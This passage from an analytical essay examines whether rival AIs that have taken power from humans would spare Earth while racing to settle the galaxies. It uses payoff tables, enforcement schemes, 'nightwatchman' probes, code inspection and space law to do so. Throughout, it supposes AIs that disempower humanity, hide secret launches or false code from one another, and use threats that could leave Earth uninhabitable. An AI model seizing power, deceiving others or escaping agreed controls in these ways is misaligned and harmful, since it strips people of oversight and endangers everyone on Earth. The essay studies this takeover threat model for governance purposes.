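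The AI must also be patient. Greenblatt notes that a motivation easily strong enough for a patient AI to accept a month's delay could fail if the AI counted that month as a loss of much more than one part in a million. Discounting the future by 1% a year would be more than enough to make the loss that large.

The AI would also have to act on such a small concern in time. Greenblatt points out that human organisations rarely act on goals that are tiny and unrelated to their other work, even when doing so would take very little effort or money. An AI that meant to spare Earth but never planned for it could pass the habitable limit within nine doublings of its industry, or about two months if industry doubled every week.

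## Whether competing AIs could agree to spare Earth and divide the stars

An AI that launches a month late to spare Earth loses 1.5 parts in 100 billion of the reachable galaxies if every rival waits too. If it waits alone, its rivals reach the contested stars first and may take them all. Competing AIs could therefore spare Earth and lose very little by waiting together, provided each could trust the others not to leave early.

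### The payoffs

Take two equal AIs, each of which can wait a month or rush. Earth survives only if both wait, because either one can ruin it alone. Measure everything in shares of the reachable universe, and assume that both AIs value every star equally. Let c be the share that a month's delay puts out of reach, e the value each AI places on a living Earth, and g the extra share an AI gains by leaving a month before its rival. Each AI's payoff is then:

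| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **AI waits** | ½ − c/2 + e | ½ − g |
| **AI rushes** | ½ + g | ½ |

If e is less than c/2 (about 75 billion stars), neither AI wants to wait, even if its rival does. If e is between c/2 and g + c/2, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that they both wait.

If the value of Earth, e, is greater than g + c/2, the AIs have only a problem of assurance. Each wants to wait if the other will, and rushes only if it doesn't trust the other to wait. An AI in this position should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is greater than g/(e − c/2). If it values Earth twice as much as the head start, it needs to be slightly more than 50% confident that its rival will wait.

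Under a strict first-comer rule with equal speeds, g, the gain from rushing, is half the universe, so the AIs escape the prisoner's dilemma only if they value Earth more than half of all reachable stars. Random variation in travel times reduces g. If arrival times vary by a thousand years, a month's lead gains only about 0.002% of the galaxies, which is still about 230 quadrillion stars. For AIs that value Earth at a billionth of the universe to escape the dilemma this way, arrival times would have to vary by more than 23 million years. AIs that care only slightly about Earth are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma unless something else makes rushing less attractive.

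People often escape such dilemmas by dealing with each other repeatedly, so that a cheat loses later business. A launch happens only once, so the penalty has to come from elsewhere. Suppose the others catch a cheat in time with probability p and take a share s of the universe away from it, while a cheat that escapes gains the other half. Cheating lowers an AI's expected share when p is greater than 1/(1 + 2s). If a cheat forfeits its whole half, the others need to catch it just over 50% of the time. If it forfeits only a tenth of the universe, they need to catch it about 83% of the time. An AI that values each additional part of the universe less than the last is easier to deter, because it would lose more by forfeiting its own half than it would gain by taking its rival's.

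Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks competition could override AIs' slight concern for humans if the AIs are in a massive industrial race, can't coordinate, and would each lose a substantial share of their resources by keeping humans alive. The payoffs above show that the last condition depends heavily on the AIs being unable to coordinate, since an AI loses a great deal by waiting a month alone but almost nothing if the others wait too. Greenblatt adds that it wouldn't help much if some AIs didn't want to expand quickly, because any that did would still do so unless the AIs coordinated or some of them fought to stop it.

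An agreement could protect Earth even if some of the AIs didn't care about it. Suppose only one of ten equal AIs does. It could give the other nine enough of its stars to make up for what they lose by waiting a month. Including the loss from its own delay, it would give up 1.5 parts in 10 billion of its holdings, which an AI willing to devote a billionth of them to Earth would accept.

The other nine might demand more, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that new technology could make blackmail easier and favour callous groups, since a group that values many lives can't credibly threaten to destroy them. If an AI is known to value Earth, its rivals can threaten to destroy it. They might take everything the AI was willing to give up to save Earth, so an AI that cared more could lose more.

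### Restraint needs everyone

Olson (2020) points out in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* that a civilization stays at home only if every participant agrees to. Expansion can start with an isolated decision to launch a single fast, self-replicating spacecraft. If ten AIs each have an independent 1% chance of breaking an agreement, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

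In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to a world government that bans interstellar colonies to preserve its control over competition, population and changing values. One lasting failure could undo all its successes. The problem gets worse as colonies multiply and spread apart, and as technology improves. If each of a million colonies has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away each year, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63%. A commenter compared the ban to North Korea's emigration controls, which thousands of people a year still evaded, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever.

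Sparing Earth is a much smaller task than banning colonies. The AIs could agree on a launch date and on limits to what they do to Earth until then, so competition would threaten the agreement only for months or years. Once the fleets had left, an AI still in the solar system would have far less to gain by taking Earth apart. It might do so anyway if it didn't care about the planet, so Earth would still need protection, but an AI could then protect it without giving up its share of the stars.

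### Before departure and after

To enforce a launch date, the AIs have to know who is able to launch. Early on, they could find out by watching energy use. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probes needs about 9 × 10²⁰ joules to reach 80% of light speed, as much energy as humanity now uses in 17 months. A finished swarm of solar collectors would supply that much in about two microseconds, so nobody would notice the energy used for a launch. Once such swarms existed, the AIs would need inspectors at one another's launchers.

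Large launchers would be hard to hide. Even one that accelerated a probe at a million times Earth's gravity would have to be about 6 million kilometres long to reach 80% of light speed, roughly 16 times the distance to the Moon. An AI might instead conceal a small rocket carrying one slow seed. At a tenth of light speed, the seed would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star and would then have to build an industry before it could launch anything else. If the other AIs found out soon enough, they could send full fleets from the solar system before then.

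They could also respond to a full launch while it was happening. Suppose an AI near the sun breaks the agreement and begins a six-hour launch, sending probes at a steady rate to galaxies in random order. A rival near Jupiter sees this 43 minutes later and immediately begins its own. If all the probes fly equally fast and keep to schedule, the rival wins about 39% of the galaxies. It wins 12.5% if it takes three hours to respond, and none if it takes six. A rival that is ready to launch therefore reduces g from half the universe to about 11%, even without further punishment.

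The danger is that an AI that has to respond within minutes will act on a false alarm. It would have little time to check what it saw, and an explosion at a power station might look like the start of a launch. Keeping the launchers unloaded, or putting inspectors where they could disable one, would give the AIs longer to check.

Once a probe has left, an AI's rivals can do little about it. If they discover it a month after it departed at 99% of light speed, even a radio signal or laser beam needs more than eight years to catch up with it. If the probe travels at a Lorentz factor of 100, the signal needs about 1,700 years. Before the launch, everything the AI owns is within a few light-hours of its rivals, so they can threaten all of it. They could still punish the AI afterwards, but with probes on the way to every galaxy it would have little to lose at home, since the solar system has only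 one of the 10²² stars it hopes to get.

In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what happens in deep space when police pursue criminals or powerful groups try to constrain weaker ones. They conclude that competing groups would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of light speed or expand en masse to claim as many resources as possible. Sandberg notes elsewhere that a group can escape permanently by settling where the others can no longer reach it. If a fugitive could sustain 99% of light speed and its pursuers only 90%, the pursuers could never reach the most distant quarter of the volume accessible to the fugitive.

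A weak AI that expects stronger ones to restrict it thus has a reason to leave Earth before they can. An agreement that only the strong AIs like could cause the early launch it was meant to prevent, so the weaker AIs need to get more from it than they would expect to get by leaving.

### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) starts from the difficulty of punishing aggressors across intergalactic distances. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might take millions of years to learn of it and respond. They might also prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to someone else. Contracts would be hard to enforce for similar reasons. If someone in Andromeda broke a promise to someone on Earth, the victim might keep honouring the deal for two million years before finding out.

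Forethought therefore proposes sending the enforcer with the settlers. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The nightwatchman would stay strong enough to defeat anyone in the new colony. It would stop probes that lacked a copy of itself or broke rules against wasteful racing, and prevent the colony from seizing other people's stars, causing enormous suffering or endangering the rest of the universe. It could also enforce voluntary contracts between star systems. Otherwise, colonists would govern themselves.

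Sending a nightwatchman with every seed is the most direct way to bind probes after they leave, because it is already present when someone tries to break the rules. It would also stop selection for speed at later launch sites, since faster offshoots could no longer depart. But every AI would have to accept it before the first launch, and a single secret seed without a nightwatchman could escape the arrangement.

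Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. Bad rules might last forever, but making the rules easy to change might also make them easy to subvert. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, one bug could endanger every colony. Different designs would reduce that risk but raise the chance that at least one was faulty. The nightwatchmen would also have to watch every colony closely, perhaps including every large industrial facility. Forethought suggests that they could switch themselves off once all reachable stars were settled and the expansion of space had cut the galaxies off from one another. It would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

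### Dividing the stars in advance

The AIs could assign every galaxy to an owner before anyone left. If they all respected the division, an AI would gain nothing by launching early, so g in the payoff table would fall to zero. Even AIs that cared only slightly about Earth could then wait without losing galaxies to a rival.

Each AI would be tempted to take galaxies assigned to the other. Suppose two AIs agree to take 10 billion galaxies each and launch together, but one also sends probes to its rival's half. If each is equally likely to arrive first, the cheater can expect to keep its own galaxies and win half of its rival's, which gives it three-quarters of the total. The extra probes take little energy. The AIs could prevent this by launching from shared sites where each checks the other's targets, or by having nightwatchmen enforce the division on arrival.

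The AIs would also have to agree on how to divide the stars. An AI that values every star equally won't accept less than it expects to win by racing. If one expects to win 70% of the stars and the other expects 50%, no division will satisfy both. AIs in the same solar system could reduce such disagreements by showing each other their factories and launchers, although each might want to keep its best technology secret. Diminishing returns would help too, because an AI that valued its second 10 billion galaxies less than its first would prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything.

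### One successor with a compromise of aims

Two AIs could also give up their separate fleets and together build a single successor to settle space for both. With only one fleet, nobody would have a reason to rush, and the successor would lose no more by delaying expansion to spare Earth than an AI without rivals would.

The AIs would have to write the compromise carefully. If the successor maximized a weighted sum of their aims and both AIs valued every star equally, it would devote all the stars to whichever aim had the larger weight, even if the weights were split 51:49. The AIs could avoid this by fixing the shares directly, or by having the successor maximize the product of the two sides' holdings, which gives equal shares if both sides are weighted equally.

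Concern for Earth could survive such a merger even if only one side had it. If an AI that would devote a billionth of its resources to Earth supplied half of the successor's aims, the successor could devote half a billionth of its own resources to Earth, enough for a delay of about two years and nine months.

The strongest objection to building a joint successor is that each AI would have to hand over its power to a mind the other had helped design. Either AI might hide a flaw that later made the successor serve that AI's aims, or keep a private seed in reserve. They could build the successor in the open, check every component together and hand over control of their industry in small instalments, so that neither had to trust the other with much at once. These steps wouldn't reveal a private seed, which they could find only by searching the solar system.

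### Checking each other's code

Software can be open to inspection in a way that human intentions can't. An AI could promise to wait if, and only if, its rival's program contained the same promise. If each could read the other's code and be sure that it was the code in use, both could wait safely. Rushing would no longer bring a head start, because each AI would rush if the other's program was written to rush.

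However, an AI could show its rival an honest program while running a different one elsewhere, and inspecting the code would not reveal hidden copies. Even a genuine program might be too complex for anyone to predict what it would do after years of learning. A rival that could read it might also find weaknesses to exploit.

Rival AIs may find it easier to check a simple device than each other's minds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that rivals could verifiably restrict their automated militaries, or let third-party "treaty bots" enforce an agreement. Such a bot could withhold power from every launcher until the agreed date. Both AIs would need to understand the bot and guard it, but neither would have to reveal its other plans. The same essay notes that such agreements could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. That is a serious risk in a permanent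 division of the stars, though a small one in an agreement on a launch date.

### Threatening to destroy the prize

The first-comer rule relies on Sandberg's assumption that an owner can deter invaders by threatening to destroy what it holds. But carrying out the threat would also leave the owner with nothing, so an attacker might expect it to surrender part of the star instead. The owner could make the threat more believable by using software to bind itself in advance and letting others verify that it had done so. The threat still wouldn't deter an attacker that wanted to stop the owner's project or keep anyone from using the star, because destroying the star would achieve that aim.

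This kind of deterrence also makes the initial race worse, because the more secure a claim becomes after settlement, the more an AI gains by arriving first. To discourage an early launch, the AIs would have to threaten what their rivals already own in the solar system, for example by promising to wreck one another's collectors if anyone broke the agreement. The threat would be strong while they owned nothing elsewhere, but carrying it out could easily make Earth uninhabitable.

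### One AI wins before launch

One AI might defeat or absorb all the others while they were still in the solar system, which would end the race. With no rivals left, the winner would lose little by sparing Earth. Whether it did so would depend on its values.

A fight that one AI wins could be better or worse for Earth than an agreement. Suppose three of ten equal AIs care enough about Earth to accept a month's delay to spare it, and each of the ten is equally likely to win. Earth then has a 30% chance of being spared, assuming it survives the fight. If the ten could make an enforceable agreement, the three could compensate the other seven and save Earth for certain. If the ten could neither agree nor defeat one another, all of them would probably rush, and the three could not protect Earth.

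An AI that kept its industry cool enough for life on Earth could grow more slowly than one that let the oceans boil, and might lose the fight as a result. A lasting truce on Earth would therefore have to limit industry as well as launches.

### Proposed rules for claiming space

Most proposals so far concern countries and companies. The main existing law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nations to claim territory in space but leaves unclear who may own what they extract there. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests working towards an international understanding that the treaty makes "seizers keepers" grabs illegal. It also suggests preparing a good way to allocate space resources in case this fails because they become too valuable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that clear rules would make other countries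 more likely to stop an illegal grab while they still could.

Delaying decisions about space conflicts with allocating it early. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends putting off these decisions, and making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, so that humanity doesn't commit itself too soon. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, warns that serious delays can require more international agreement than anyone can achieve. It suggests that settling how to allocate property and restrict weapons in space may be more promising.

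The most detailed plan is AI 2040, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). A supplement to the plan suggests using a nightwatchman to enforce property rights between stars, and Forethought took the idea of the nightwatchman from it.

Critics object to who would own that property. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that the plan would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent ownership of the cosmos, with some people buying other people's galaxies. Those left behind would be rich by the standards of 2026 but would form a permanent underclass. Making the division permanent would prevent a race, but it would also make the division's unfairness permanent. The temporary arrangements Forethought prefers would avoid this, but they would give everyone a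 reason to prepare for the next contest.

AIs that had taken power from humans would have no reason to obey these rules just because humans wrote them. But they might use the rules if they needed to divide the stars quickly and had no better plan, since rivals often find it easier to accept an existing boundary than to negotiate a new one. Rules that protected Earth could then help keep it safe even if the AIs cared little about it. People would have more influence if they built such limits into AIs, launchers and power systems while they still controlled them.
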